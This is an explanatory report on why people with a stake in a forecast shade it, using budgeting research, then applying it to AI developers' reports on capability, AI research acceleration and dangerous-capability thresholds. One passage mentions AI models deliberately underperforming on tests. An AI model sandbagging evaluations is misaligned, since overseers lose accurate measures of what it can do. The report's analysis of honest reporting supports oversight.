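# How to get honest forecasts from people with a stake in them, and what this means for AI developers' reports on capability and risk

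## Forecasts made by people with a stake in them

Companies, government departments and charities base their plans on forecasts from their own people, such as how much a sales office will sell next year, what a bridge will cost or when a piece of software will be ready. The people who supply these forecasts usually know the work best, but they also tend to have a stake in the answer, because the forecasts affect their bonus, their funding or how closely a superior watches them.

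Accounting researchers have studied the results for more than seventy years, mostly in annual company budgets. Covaleski, Evans and colleagues (2007), in *Budgeting Research*, trace the literature back to a 1952 field study by the organizational theorist Chris Argyris, which described how budgets encouraged gaming and discouraged staff. The problem now matters outside corporate finance too, because the companies that build the most capable AI systems write their own forecasts of what those systems will do and their own assessments of the danger, and have a large stake in both.

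### A budget of 85

Suppose a firm makes water pumps, and every autumn its headquarters asks the head of its northern division how many pumps the division will sell next year. This is called bottom-up planning, or participative budgeting, because the people who will carry out the plan help to set its figures. After going through the order book and talking to regular customers, the division head expects to sell 100 pumps, but puts 85 in the budget sent to headquarters.

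The difference is budgetary slack, the gap between what a manager expects and the easier figure the manager puts in the budget. Output slack is expected output minus budgeted output, here 100 − 85 = 15 pumps. Cost slack is budgeted cost minus expected cost, because a higher cost budget is easier to meet. If the division head expects to spend $60,000 and asks for $70,000, cost slack is $10,000. This kind of slack is called padding, and a manager creates it by asking for more money or time than the work is expected to need. At a price of $1,000 a pump, the two gaps combine as follows.

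| | Division head expects | Budget | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | $100,000 | $85,000 | $15,000 |
| Cost | $60,000 | $70,000 | $10,000 |
| Profit | $40,000 | $15,000 | $25,000 |

Headquarters is looking at a plan for $15,000 of profit from a manager who expects $40,000.

This gives the division head an easy year. If the bonus starts at the budgeted figure, selling 88 pumps still earns one, though the division head would privately call that a bad result. The rest of the firm is worse off. The factory schedules and buys steel for only 85 pumps, so when orders for 100 come in, 15 customers wait or go elsewhere. The spare $10,000 in the northern budget might have paid for advertising in the south.

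A budget can differ from the expected figure without misleading anyone. Douthit and Stevens (2015), in *The Robustness of Honesty Effects on Budget Proposals*, distinguish budgetary slack from the broader idea of organizational slack, a margin of spare resources that some researchers consider healthy because it steadies a firm in lean times. If the division head tells headquarters that 100 is likely and 85 is safe, and headquarters chooses to plan on 85, both sides know the same things. The problem arises when only the division head knows that 100 is likely. The division head then has private information, which is what the reporter knows about the true figure and the recipient does not.

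### Why headquarters asks at all

Headquarters could set the figure itself instead of asking for it, and some firms do roughly that. Masschelein's *The Budgeting Process* describes a top-down method that the technology investor Ben Horowitz recommends for start-ups. Horowitz argues that asking engineers what they need produces a bloated budget. The company first decides what it can afford, based for example on its sales growth or the loss it will accept. It then holds back 10% to 25% of that sum, hands out the rest and tells managers to do their best with it. A group that can show it would achieve more with more money gets some of the reserve.

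The drawback of this method is that top management plans without the knowledge of its sales staff, who understand customers and demand better. Masschelein thinks the method is still worthwhile for a young company whose main worry is running out of cash, but much less so for a large company with many businesses, where no one at the top can follow every product. Argyris had recommended participation in budgeting as a cure for the damage he saw budgets do. Participation brings local knowledge into the plan, but it also gives the people who hold that knowledge a chance to slant it.

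Most firms seem to negotiate their budgets, combining top-down and bottom-up planning. Shastri and Stout (2008), in *Budgeting*, surveyed accounting and finance staff at for-profit companies, mostly American, and 69.2% said their budgets were set this way. The questionnaire went to 29,501 people, of whom 815 completed it, and the researchers kept 720 responses. The survey is therefore a weak guide to exact proportions, though it is plausible that negotiated budgets are common.

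In a 1985 model by the accounting researchers Rick Antle and Gary Eppen, which Douthit and Stevens use as their starting point, a superior learns little by asking a subordinate who cares only about money. Suppose a project will bring in 100 and cost between 50 and 90. Both sides know how likely each cost is, but only the subordinate learns the actual cost. The subordinate requests a budget, and the superior either funds the project or drops it. If the project goes ahead, the superior keeps the revenue minus the budget, and the subordinate keeps the budget minus the actual cost.

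Suppose the cost is 60. An honest request for 60 leaves the subordinate with nothing and the superior with 40, while a request for 90 leaves the subordinate with 30 and the superior with 10. The superior, who can't see the true cost, accepts the request for 90 because refusing would leave them with nothing. The same reasoning holds whatever the cost is, so a purely self-interested subordinate always asks for 90, and the superior learns nothing from the request. People in laboratory versions of this game pad their requests less than the model predicts. But the model does isolate what makes the problem hard, which is that the superior never finds out the true cost, even afterwards.

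### One number, several jobs

The incentive to shade a forecast comes largely from how headquarters uses it. Masschelein's *What are budgets (good for)?* lists the uses of a budget, and the figure of 85 pumps can serve all of them. The factory, the warehouse and the purchasing office use it to coordinate their work. Headquarters uses it, along with the other divisions' figures, to decide where to invest. The figure is also the division head's target, and a year later headquarters judges the division head against it, with consequences for pay and promotion.

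Headquarters wants the division head's best guess so that it can coordinate divisions and allocate resources. The division head wants a figure that is easy to beat, because the same figure will be used to set targets and judge performance. Masschelein explains that employees know their answer will be used for both purposes and so have reason to game it. Most of Shastri and Stout's respondents (78%) said that managers' pay depended partly on meeting financial goals in the budget. When asked what kept budgeting from adding more value, some complained of "fluff" in the figures and blamed the reward system.

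A firm could keep one figure for planning and another for judging people. Arnold and Artz (2019), in *The use of a single budget or separate budgets for planning*, report that most firms use a single budget level for both, although earlier researchers had advised against it. Their survey of management accounting executives suggests that firms do this because a target that differs from the firm's own plan loses credibility with the people who have to meet it.

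The same person can distort a forecast in different ways depending on who receives it. *Gaming the forecast* (2014), a blog post from the software vendor SAS, describes seven games that people play with sales forecasts, taken from a list by John Mello, who writes about forecasting in supply chains. One is hedging, in which a salesperson overstates expected sales so that the factory will set aside enough stock. Another is sandbagging, in which the salesperson understates them to keep the sales quota low. The post half-jokingly advises doing both, by sending the high figure to the supply planners and the low one to the sales managers.

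### Where a wrong number comes from

When a forecast misses, the cause may be honest error, shading by the reporter or pressure from above. The recipient usually can't tell which. Suppose the northern division ends the year with 92 pumps sold against its budget of 85. Headquarters sees that the division beat its budget by 7. What happened is a sum of two parts:

actual − budgeted = (actual − expected) + (expected − budgeted)

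92 − 85 = (92 − 100) + (100 − 85) = −8 + 15 = 7

The division head hid 15 by budgeting 85 while expecting 100, and was too optimistic by 8 because the result was 92. An honest manager who expected 85, budgeted 85 and then had a good year could also have finished 7 ahead. Headquarters sees only the 7, so it can't tell how much a manager hid or how wrong the manager's real forecast was.

The first category is honest error, where a forecast is wrong although the forecaster reported what they believed. Such errors need not cancel out over the years, so a steady lean in one direction does not prove manipulation. McKinsey's *Better forecasting for large capital projects* describes the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take and what it will cost even when one knows that most similar tasks ran late or over budget. A project office could therefore overrun ten times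 in a row while believing every estimate it gave.

The second category is deliberate shading by the reporter. Mello (2009), in *The Impact of Sales Forecast Game Playing on Supply Chains*, uses the term game playing for the intentional manipulation of a forecast to benefit a person, a group or a whole firm. The best-known form is sandbagging, in which a person or company knowingly understates what it can do. Managers can do this as well as subordinates. *What is Sandbagging?*, a guide by the training company Corporate Finance Institute, includes managers who talk down a company's prospects to shareholders, knowing that the results will be better. AI researchers also use the word for an AI model that deliberately performs below its ability in a test, which is a separate problem from a company understating what its model can do. Shading can also take the form of silence. In the game Mello calls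 withholding, a salesperson who knows the quarter's sales will fall short keeps quiet until the quarter ends.

Pressure from superiors leads people to report numbers they don't believe and might not have chosen themselves. The division head who expects 100 may write 110 because headquarters has promised its lenders a good year. Mello calls this "enforcing", which means keeping the forecast above expected sales so that it matches the company's goals. In the formula, the second bracket becomes 100 − 110 = −10.

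The pressure can also push towards slack. Davis, DeZoort and Kopp (2006), in *The Effect of Obedience Pressure and Perceived Responsibility*, gave 77 management accountants a budgeting case in which an immediate superior pressed them to add slack against explicit company policy. Almost half did so, although a majority of participants called this unfair, unjust or contrary to their duties. Those who gave in also felt less responsible for the budget than those who refused. No jobs were at risk in the experiment, so it can't show how often this happens in offices, but it does show that professionals who know a rule and agree with it will often break it on request.

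Pressure of this kind ran through the whole of Toshiba, the Japanese conglomerate. *Toshiba just lost its CEO to a huge accounting scandal* (Smith, 2015) reports that outside investigators found operating profits overstated by 151.8 billion yen, about $1.22 billion, since 2008, and that the chief executive had known of the practice. The investigators described a culture in which staff could not challenge management's decisions and employees felt cornered by demanding profit targets. An auditor can check reports of past profits against invoices and contracts, but has much less to check a forecast against.

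The choice of remedy depends on whether the recipient is pressuring the forecaster, because most schemes for honest forecasting assume an honest recipient. Jensen (2003), in *Paying People to Lie*, argues that when pay depends on meeting a budget, superiors and subordinates both lie as they draw it up. Better incentives for the division head accomplish little if headquarters has already decided which number it wants.

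### What AI developers report about themselves

In this report, "AI developers" means companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies publish three kinds of estimate about themselves.

A capability forecast is a developer's estimate of what its models will be able to do and by when, such as doing a skilled research engineer's job within two years. Investors use these forecasts to value the company, governments and the public use them to prepare, and the developer's own staff use them to plan their work.

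A threshold finding is a developer's conclusion about whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that the developer has said will trigger stronger safeguards or other action. A typical threshold is the ability to give substantial help to someone trying to build a biological weapon. Developers publish these thresholds in a safety framework, their policy for assessing and limiting severe risks. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Developers report the findings to the public, usually when they release a model, and to the staff who must put the safeguards in place.

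A risk report is a developer's published assessment of how much severe risk its models and practices pose, considering safeguards as well as the models' abilities. Its readers are the public, the company's staff and, increasingly, regulators, since California, New York and the European Union have adopted rules on such reporting.

Each of these serves several purposes at once, as the pump budget did. A threshold finding is a measurement, but under the developer's own policy it also triggers safeguards that cost money and may delay a release. A risk report informs regulators and also gives them grounds to step in or to leave the company alone.

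A developer also has much more private information than a division head does. Developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before any release, and they may never release some of them. Anthropic used its model Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Before a release, outsiders can test a model only if the company lets them. Afterward they can test the public version, but they still don't see the internal test records, the versions without safeguards, the logs of what the model did on the company's own computers or the details of who had access to it. Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold much of this, including competition, security and the danger that a published test could also serve as instructions for causing harm. Some of the evidence is unwritten judgments that employees have formed over months of working with a model,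 which is why Anthropic has surveyed its own staff.

An estimate from an AI developer is therefore reported twice by people with a stake in it. Researchers report to their managers, much as the division head reports to headquarters, and the company then reports to the world. Managers can change how they pay people, ask for the raw data or give the question to another team. The public can do none of this to the company, and regulators can do only some of it. So for any method of getting honest estimates, we need to know whether it works on people inside an organization and whether it still works when the reporter is the whole company.

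## Work out in which direction the estimate is likely to be wrong

Someone who can't check a forecast can still work out which way the forecaster would like to skew it. They can list the answers the forecaster could plausibly give and what would happen to the forecaster after each one. If one answer would lead to clearly better treatment than the true answer, the estimate is probably skewed towards it.

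If the head of the pump division submits a budget of 85, the year will be easy and will probably end in a bonus. A budget of 100 carries about an even chance of missing the target, and a budget of 110 would probably mean having to explain a shortfall in January. Headquarters should therefore expect a figure that is too low. People with other incentives may err in a different direction.

| Who answers, and what | After a low answer | After a high answer | Likely error |
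|---|---|---|---|
| Division head: how many pumps will you sell? | Easy target, likely bonus | Hard target, likely no bonus | Too low |
| Department head: how much money do you need next year? | Tight year, risk of overspending | Money to spare | Too high |
| Promoter of a bridge: what will it cost? | Approval | Rejection | Too low |

The department head tends to overestimate costs, while the bridge promoter tends to underestimate them. Nobody is about to abolish the department, so its head risks little by asking for more, and will have to explain any overspending. The promoter needs approval, often in competition with other projects. By the time the true cost emerges, the bridge is half built, and the government will probably pay to finish it. So it helps to ask whether someone reporting a cost estimate needs the figure to win approval or will have to keep within it later.

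The exercise predicts a direction only. How far the reporter goes depends on their conscience and on the chance that someone will notice.

### What managers admit

Managers' own accounts support the prediction for budgets. Prendergast surveyed unit managers at four large companies in the west of Ireland for *Budgetary Slack in Ireland* (1999) and received 74 usable replies from 91 people. Of these managers, 84% agreed with statements implying that their colleagues built slack into their budgets. In a 1973 study that Prendergast cites for comparison, 80% of managers bargained for slack. Only about a quarter of the Irish managers (19 of 74) gave answers implying slack in their own cost centre. Some of the gap could arise because a few notorious padders give everyone the impression that padding is normal, but Prendergast suspected that people were less honest about their own units.

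Managers also seem to build in more slack when missing the budget has worse consequences for them. Merchant (1985), in *Budgeting and the propensity to create budgetary slack*, found managers more inclined to create slack when a tight budget forced them into frequent short-term adjustments to avoid overspending. A dissertation, *An examination of budget slack within an expectancy theory framework*, compared five possible causes of slack and found the strongest relationship with the budget's link to the company's reward system. The results for budget pressure and participation were inconclusive.

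But incentives alone did not explain the Irish results. Prendergast tested whether managers reported more slack when they had more say in the budget, when the company put more weight on it or when their work depended on other units. None of these was a statistically significant predictor of slack. The company that put the most weight on budgets had the least slack. Its managers said in interviews that the finance department knew their costs too well for padding to get through. At another company, top management could compare a unit's proposed costs with what an outside supplier would charge.

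The forecaster's incentive therefore suggests the likely direction of the error, and the recipient's knowledge limits its size. A regulator reading an AI developer's report knows far less about the developer's work than that finance department knew about its units, so a developer that wants to bias its estimates can bias them more.

### When this year's result sets next year's target

An answer may have consequences a year or more later. Suppose headquarters pays the division head $100 for every pump sold above target, then sets next year's target equal to this year's sales. The division could sell 100 pumps in each of two years. The table compares selling 100 in both years with stopping at 92 in the first.

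| | Sells 100 in year one | Sells 92 in year one |
|---|---|---|
| Year one target | 85 | 85 |
| Year one bonus | $1,500 | $700 |
| Year two target | 100 | 92 |
| Year two bonus, selling 100 | $0 | $800 |
| Total | $1,500 | $1,500 |

Each extra pump sold in year one earns the division head $100 that year and costs them $100 the next. If selling the last eight takes any effort, they do better by not selling them. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Good results this year raise next year's target, which gives people a reason to hold back.

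The standard model comes from Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole's *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (1983), in which a planner pays a firm a fixed sum plus a bonus for each unit it produces. The firm's productivity is either high or low, and only the firm knows which. The planner wants even a low-productivity firm to keep operating, so the terms must cover that firm's costs. A high-productivity firm makes a profit on the same terms, and it profits more when the planner thinks low productivity is more likely. If it produces a lot in the first year, it can therefore expect harsher terms in the second, so it may produce less to hide its productivity. The planner can counter this by offering a bigger first-year bonus than would otherwise make sense, which gives a high-productivity firm more reason to reveal its productivity.

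The result depends on the planner being unable to promise not to change the terms. Freixas and colleagues think this assumption is usually realistic, and suggest that the effect extends beyond planned economies to any long relationship in which one side learns about the other. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how often firms hold back, though they note that managers in planned economies had long recognized the problem.

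The ratchet also undermines checking forecasts against results. If a division head budgets 85 and deliberately stops at 92, the forecast looks nearly right. This check works best when the forecaster can't control the result.

### Public works: error or lie?

The best-known evidence that promoters understate costs comes from transport. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) covers 258 rail, road, bridge and tunnel projects in 20 countries, worth $90 billion in total. It compares each project's final construction cost with the estimate at the time of the decision to build, both in fixed prices. Final costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of projects and were 28% higher on average. The average overrun was 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads.

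Flyvbjerg and colleagues answer promoters' objections that early estimates are bound to be rough and that projects change along the way. They reply that decision-makers relied on the early estimate, and that merely rough estimates would miss in both directions. They also cite research showing that promoters routinely leave out foreseeable costs, such as safety work, and add them later. The Channel Tunnel's 1987 share prospectus described 10% as a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs, but the tunnel ended up costing twice the forecast.

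Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that the forecasters mostly did not believe their own numbers. Their main evidence is that estimates did not improve over 70 years, although forecasters had better methods and many past overruns to learn from. They argue that an entire profession would not keep making the same honest mistake for that long. They also cite interviews by the planning scholar Martin Wachs, in which planners, engineers and economists who had worked on American transit projects said they had "cooked" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One planner had repeatedly lowered a project's estimated costs and raised its predicted passenger numbers to please a local elected official.

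In the paper's abstract, the researchers write that error cannot explain the underestimates, but in the body they say they have not given final proof that lying is the main cause. For that, they would need to question many forecasters about their intentions. Wachs did question some, and he called most of his own evidence circumstantial.

The argument from learning also seems weaker than they suggest. A large project can take a decade, so an individual planner may see only a few of their own forecasts tested, and the planning fallacy can survive a long record of overruns. The researchers also don't examine an explanation that requires neither optimism nor lying. Suppose two bridges would each cost $100 million, and honest engineers estimate one at $80 million and the other at $120 million. The government builds the one that looks cheaper, and it overruns by 25%. The estimates were right on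 average, but the government chose the one that was too low. If governments regularly chose projects this way, a study of finished projects would find overruns almost everywhere, in every decade.

Some mixture of these causes is likely. An agency could also produce low estimates without anyone lying, by giving the work to its most optimistic analysts. Under every explanation the estimate is too low, so a recipient can raise it in line with past overruns without knowing the motive. Motive matters more when the recipient is deciding whether to punish somebody.

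### Signs of shading in past forecasts

A recipient with a record of earlier forecasts and results can look for patterns that honest error is unlikely to produce. Errors that always fall on the same side are the easiest to spot. If overruns and underruns were equally likely, ten overruns in a row would happen about once in a thousand times. Such a run is unlikely to be bad luck, but it could still result from the planning fallacy or from choosing projects because they looked cheap.

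Results can also bunch just above a target. If 50 divisions forecast honestly, about as many should finish slightly below budget as slightly above. If 20 finish one or two pumps above and almost none finish one or two below, the target is probably affecting the results. Some managers may have known all along that they would pass it, and then stopped selling or held back December orders until January. Others may have made a last effort to reach it, as the target was meant to encourage. Headquarters would have to check the timing of the orders to tell which happened.

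The most useful sign is an error that changes with the forecaster's reward, because an honest forecaster has no reason to change the number when only the audience or the payment changes. The salesperson who sends a high forecast to the factory and a low one to the sales managers is a clear example. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that incentives may also explain why cost overruns are lower for roads than for railways and tunnels. Most American highway money goes to the states by formula, without competition, so a state has less need to make a road look cheap. Overruns on roads averaged 8% in North America and 22% in Europe, though the difference was not statistically significant. They present this explanation as speculation, and railways and tunnels may just be harder to estimate. A convincing test would compare the same kind of work under two different rewards.

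### How much does AI speed up AI research?

AI developers use their own models to write code and run experiments, and they estimate how much this speeds up their research. The estimate matters because a large enough speed-up could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with less and less human help. Considering who hears the estimate gives a mixed answer about whether it is likely to be too high or too low.

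| Audience | Answer that suits the developer | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | High | A company that improves its models faster may earn back what it spends on them |
| Recruits | Probably high | Researchers want the best tools, though some may avoid a company that is automating their job |
| Regulators | Usually low | A large speed-up is a warning sign and may bring closer supervision |
| Rivals | Unclear | A high figure could discourage them or make them race harder |

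The evidence is strongest for investors. Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, told a summit at Berkeley that recursive self-improvement was "becoming a key component of the AI investment thesis", as The Next Web reported. The entry for recruits is a guess.

The entry for regulators has exceptions, because a developer that wants governments to act may prefer a high figure. Anthropic, for example, argues that the world should have the option of slowing AI development, and a fast pace of self-improvement supports that argument.

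When a developer is worried about helping rivals, the details matter more than the headline number. The research organization METR examined how far AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, with the stated aim of removing information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk.

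#### Google DeepMind's two answers

In October 2026 Google released a safety report on its new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), which lists "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" among its findings, in a chapter on the danger of losing control of AI. On 29 November, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities. He made the comments in a Financial Times interview, according to *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (Faridi, 2026).

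This fits the table, with a low answer in the safety report and a high one in the financial press. But the two statements may not be about the same quantity. The News International describes the approach Kavukcuoglu was praising as AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. In October, Google had already listed a second finding, that some components of its research were becoming automated while humans remained involved. Both statements can be true. Suppose coding takes up 20 of the 100 days needed to build a model, and AI makes it five times faster. Coding then takes 4 days and the whole job takes 84, a speed-up of about 19%. An executive might call AI a major factor in this, while a safety team looking at the whole process might call the change insignificant.

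Timing could explain some of the rest. The October report covers one model, while Kavukcuoglu spoke after the company had launched four Gemini 4 models.

The contrast between the two statements suggests that someone may have adjusted a number to suit the audience, but it doesn't prove it. Google could settle the matter by giving both audiences the same figure, based on the same definition. Until it does, investors and regulators should each read both the safety report and the interviews.

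Developers can also get low figures because they measure real work inside a company, which is messier and harder to finish than a benchmark task. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared two estimates of the length of task that AI can complete with 80% reliability, one from companies' own data and one projected from benchmark scores. The projected lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A low internal figure may also suit a company that wants to avoid supervision.

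#### Anthropic's eightfold figure

Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* gives a much larger number. According to its opening, the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but further down the comparison is between the second quarter of 2026 and 2024. The choice of baseline changes the multiple because code per engineer stayed flat until 2024 and started to climb in 2025. If an engineer wrote 100 lines a day through 2024 and 200 in 2025, the average for 2021 to 2025 would be 120. An engineer now writing 800 lines a day would be producing eight times the 2024 figure but less than seven times the 2021 to 2025 average.

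Anthropic adds that eightfold is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. It also reports a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff. Their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, and Anthropic says the real figure was probably somewhat lower. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) judged that an earlier staff survey at the company gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

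METR's estimate in November was lower than either of Anthropic's figures. As Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Code volume, personal output and the pace of progress are different things, so the gap doesn't show that Anthropic exaggerated. Kwa, a METR researcher who analysed the eightfold figure, points out that work other than coding can be a bottleneck. If engineers spend half their time on such work, and every piece of code needs its share of it, then even instant coding could only double their output. An eightfold rise would mean that the other work had sped up too, or that much of the new code needed less thought and was probably worth less.

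An inflated figure would have helped Anthropic with investors and strengthened its case for a slowdown, so the caveats count in its favour. However, they appear well into the essay, so a reader who stops after the opening sees the eightfold figure without them.

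## Separate the forecast from the reward or penalty

A recipient who knows which way an estimate is biased can try to correct it, but has to guess by how much. It may be better to remove the forecaster's reason to bias the estimate. If the head of the pump division would get the same pay and treatment whether they wrote 85 or 100, they might as well write what they believe.

Jensen, an economist, made this argument about company budgets in a 2001 article in the *Harvard Business Review* and in a longer paper two years later. He wanted firms to keep budgets, which they need for planning, but stop paying people for meeting them, because such pay rewards managers for gaming the target both when they set it and when they try to reach it.

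### A bonus with a floor and a cap

In the bonus plan Jensen regards as typical, a manager gets no bonus until performance reaches about 80% of the target. The bonus then rises with performance up to about 120%, where the company caps it.

Suppose a division expects a profit of $1 million, or 100 units of $10,000 each. Its head earns a $20,000 bonus for reaching 80% of the profit target and another $1,000 for each further percentage point, up to $60,000 at 120%. The table compares this plan with a flat rate of $400 per unit of profit. In every row the division earns the expected 100 units, and only the target changes.

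| Target | Profit as a share of target | Bonus with floor and cap | Bonus at a flat rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 77% | $0 | $40,000 |
| 110 | 91% | $30,900 | $40,000 |
| 100 | 100% | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| 90 | 111% | $51,100 | $40,000 |
| 84 | 119% | $59,000 | $40,000 |

Under the first plan, an honest target of 100 pays $40,000, while talking headquarters down to 84 pays about $59,000 for the same year's work. Superiors know this, and Jensen says they respond by overstating what their subordinates can do, so nobody in the negotiation has a reason to give an accurate figure.

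Other departments then act on the bad figure. Jensen describes a regional sales chief at a large beverage company who forecast far too little demand for one quarter so that he could easily beat the forecast, and insisted the estimate was accurate. The operations staff believed him, and the region ran out of the company's main product over a holiday season.

The floor and cap also distort what managers do during the year. With a target of 100, a manager heading for 79 earns no bonus, but one more unit of profit would bring $20,000. That manager is tempted to pull a sale forward from January, even at a loss to the firm. To book sales in time, managers at one heavy equipment maker shipped unfinished machines from England to the Netherlands and completed them there at great expense. A manager heading for 60 has already lost the bonus and has reason to move next year's costs into this year. A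 manager at 120 gains nothing by selling more before January.

Removing the floor and cap does not help if the rate of pay still rises with performance. In January 2001 the carmaker Chrysler began paying dealers according to the share of a monthly sales target they met. They got nothing up to 75%, $150 a car from there to just under 100%, $250 a car up to 110% and $500 a car beyond that. A dealer with a target of 100 who sold 100 cars in April and 100 in May would collect $50,000. If the dealer made 15 of the April buyers wait until May, it would sell 85 cars and then 115, and collect $12,750 plus $57,500, or $70,250. Chrysler's sales fell 18% that April, while the market fell about 10%. Jensen thinks dealers were probably delaying sales, while Chrysler's chief executive said that dealers who feared missing their goals had ordered fewer cars.

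### Pay that ignores the target

Jensen's remedy is the flat rate in the last column of the table. The division head earns $40,000 on a profit of 100 whatever the target was, so they have no financial reason to argue for a lower target. They also gain nothing beyond a little interest by shifting profit between years. Headquarters can still use the budget to plan.

For the remedy to work, promotions must not depend on the target either. Headquarters must also not base next year's pay rate on this year's result, because that would bring back the ratchet effect. Jensen suggests setting the terms several years ahead, based on long-term growth projections, but admits that this is hard.

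Straight-line pay also leaves managers a reason to ask for too much capital, since spare money may raise profit a little and costs the division nothing. Jensen prefers to measure performance by economic profit, which is profit minus the cost of the capital a division uses, because it is not a ratio. Managers can raise a ratio such as return on assets by turning down worthwhile investments. Economic profit also charges the division for spare capital. If capital costs 10% a year, a division holding $10,000 it does not need loses $1,000 of measured profit. At the flat rate above, that lowers its head's pay by only $40, which will not stop a manager determined to ask for too much.

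A flat rate also doesn't make people honest about their results, since every extra unit they report still earns them money. Jensen accepts this, and says firms still need good controls and heavy penalties for people caught lying. In theory, a flat rate could even produce bigger lies. A manager just short of a target can collect a large bonus with a small lie, while a manager on a flat rate needs a large lie to collect as much.

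Cadsby, Song and Tapon tested this with 158 students at a Canadian university in *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?*. The students made words from jumbled letters in seven one-minute rounds and reported their own scores, which the researchers could secretly compare with the work. One group earned $0.40 a word, and another earned $3.60 for every round with nine words or more. Students with the nine-word target claimed an average of 4.34 words they had not made, compared with 1.52 for those paid by the word, and 54% over-claimed at least once, compared with 33%. The two groups produced about the same number of real words, so the target increased cheating with no clear gain in output.

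The experiment supports Jensen on the reporting of past results. It did not test forecasts, because the students never proposed their own targets. It also shows that a flat rate can fail, since one student made 38 of the flat-rate group's 79 false claims.

Many managers would object that targets make people work harder. Jensen quotes a review by Edwin Locke, who studies goal-setting, in which about 90% of more than 500 studies had positive results. Locke also cites an average improvement of 16% in real organizations. Jensen answers that such studies rarely measure the losses from gaming. He guesses that these losses usually exceed the gains, but concedes that good statistical evidence is lacking. His claim that ending gaming could raise productivity by 50% to 100% relies heavily on a 1952 study by one man who kept secret records in a single machine shop.

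A goal can also tempt people to lie when no money depends on it. Jensen cites a laboratory study by Maurice Schweitzer and colleagues, who measured how often people who had come close to a goal lied about their score. People lied 14.8% of the time when the experimenters had only asked them to do their best, 34.8% when they had a goal without a reward, and 48% when reaching the goal earned them money. Taking away the money therefore removed less than half of the extra lying that came with a paid goal. Something similar may happen at an AI developer, where many staff care a great deal about how their model performs, whatever their bonus depends on.

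The hardest problem for flat pay is coordination. The factory needs a reliable forecast to decide how many pumps to build. Under flat pay, the division head has no reason to lie about the forecast, but also no reason to work it out carefully. If they say 100 without much thought and then sell 120, they earn more while 20 customers wait for pumps. Headquarters therefore has reason to keep some kind of target and to care whether the division hits it. The economist Martin Weitzman analysed a Soviet bonus formula that did this by rewarding managers for setting an accurate target as well as for beating it.

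### Keeping two budgets

A firm could also use two numbers, a forecast of 100 for planning the factory and a target of 90 for setting the bonus. This works only if headquarters does not derive one from the other. A division head who learns that the target is always 90% of the forecast can lower the target to 84 by forecasting about 93.

Most firms start the year with a single budget figure for both planning and judging people, partly to keep the target credible. But Arnold and Artz also found that firms often adjust the figure differently for each purpose as the year goes on.

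A laboratory experiment suggests that using a single budget for both planning and evaluation can even make people more cooperative. In *Using negotiated budgets for planning and performance evaluation* (Arnold and Gillenkirch, 2015), subordinates negotiated budgets with superiors. They proposed higher figures and performed better afterwards when the superior needed the budget for planning as well as evaluation. The effect tended to be larger, especially on performance, when the superior had to use one budget for both purposes, and the gain more than made up for the lost flexibility. Perhaps subordinates are less likely to understate what they can achieve when they see that somebody needs the number for more than judging them. If so, recipients have a reason to explain what a forecast is for, though the negotiation was artificial and a department of 500 people may behave differently.

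Firms vary in how closely they tie pay and evaluation to the budget. Tan and Low, in *Budgeting Practice in Singapore*, found that about 43% of firms tied pay to budget performance, well below the 78% of respondents who reported such a link in Shastri and Stout's survey. About half of the Singapore firms set budget targets to evaluate staff. Bhimani et al. (2024) surveyed 380 British and Australian firms, which overwhelmingly still relied on the annual budget for planning and control but used it less for judging performance. Nearly a third also used rolling budgets, which managers update and extend through the year. Few companies have abandoned budgets, as the Swedish bank Svenska Handelsbanken did in 1970, and Jensen does not think they need to. He proposes changing only the pay scheme.

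### A finding that could halt development

Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, attached a heavy penalty to finding that a model had reached a capability threshold before the required safeguards were ready. The policy specified the safeguards needed at each threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the think tank GovAI, explains that Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put them in place in time. A footnote let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor was passing the same threshold without equivalent protection, but many readers took the commitment to be binding.

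The penalty mattered little while Anthropic could meet the requirements. The next thresholds covered models that could substantially help a state with moderate resources develop weapons, such as biological weapons, or that could dramatically speed up AI research. Readers generally understood the policy to require protection against theft by state-backed hackers once models reached those thresholds.

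Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing these thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to build such strong protection in that time without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down almost as much. Declaring that a threshold had been crossed could therefore have done the company extreme damage. He describes an "enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its models lacked the dangerous capabilities and that its safeguards were on track. He says he felt this pressure, but he does not think the company made any unreasonable calls.

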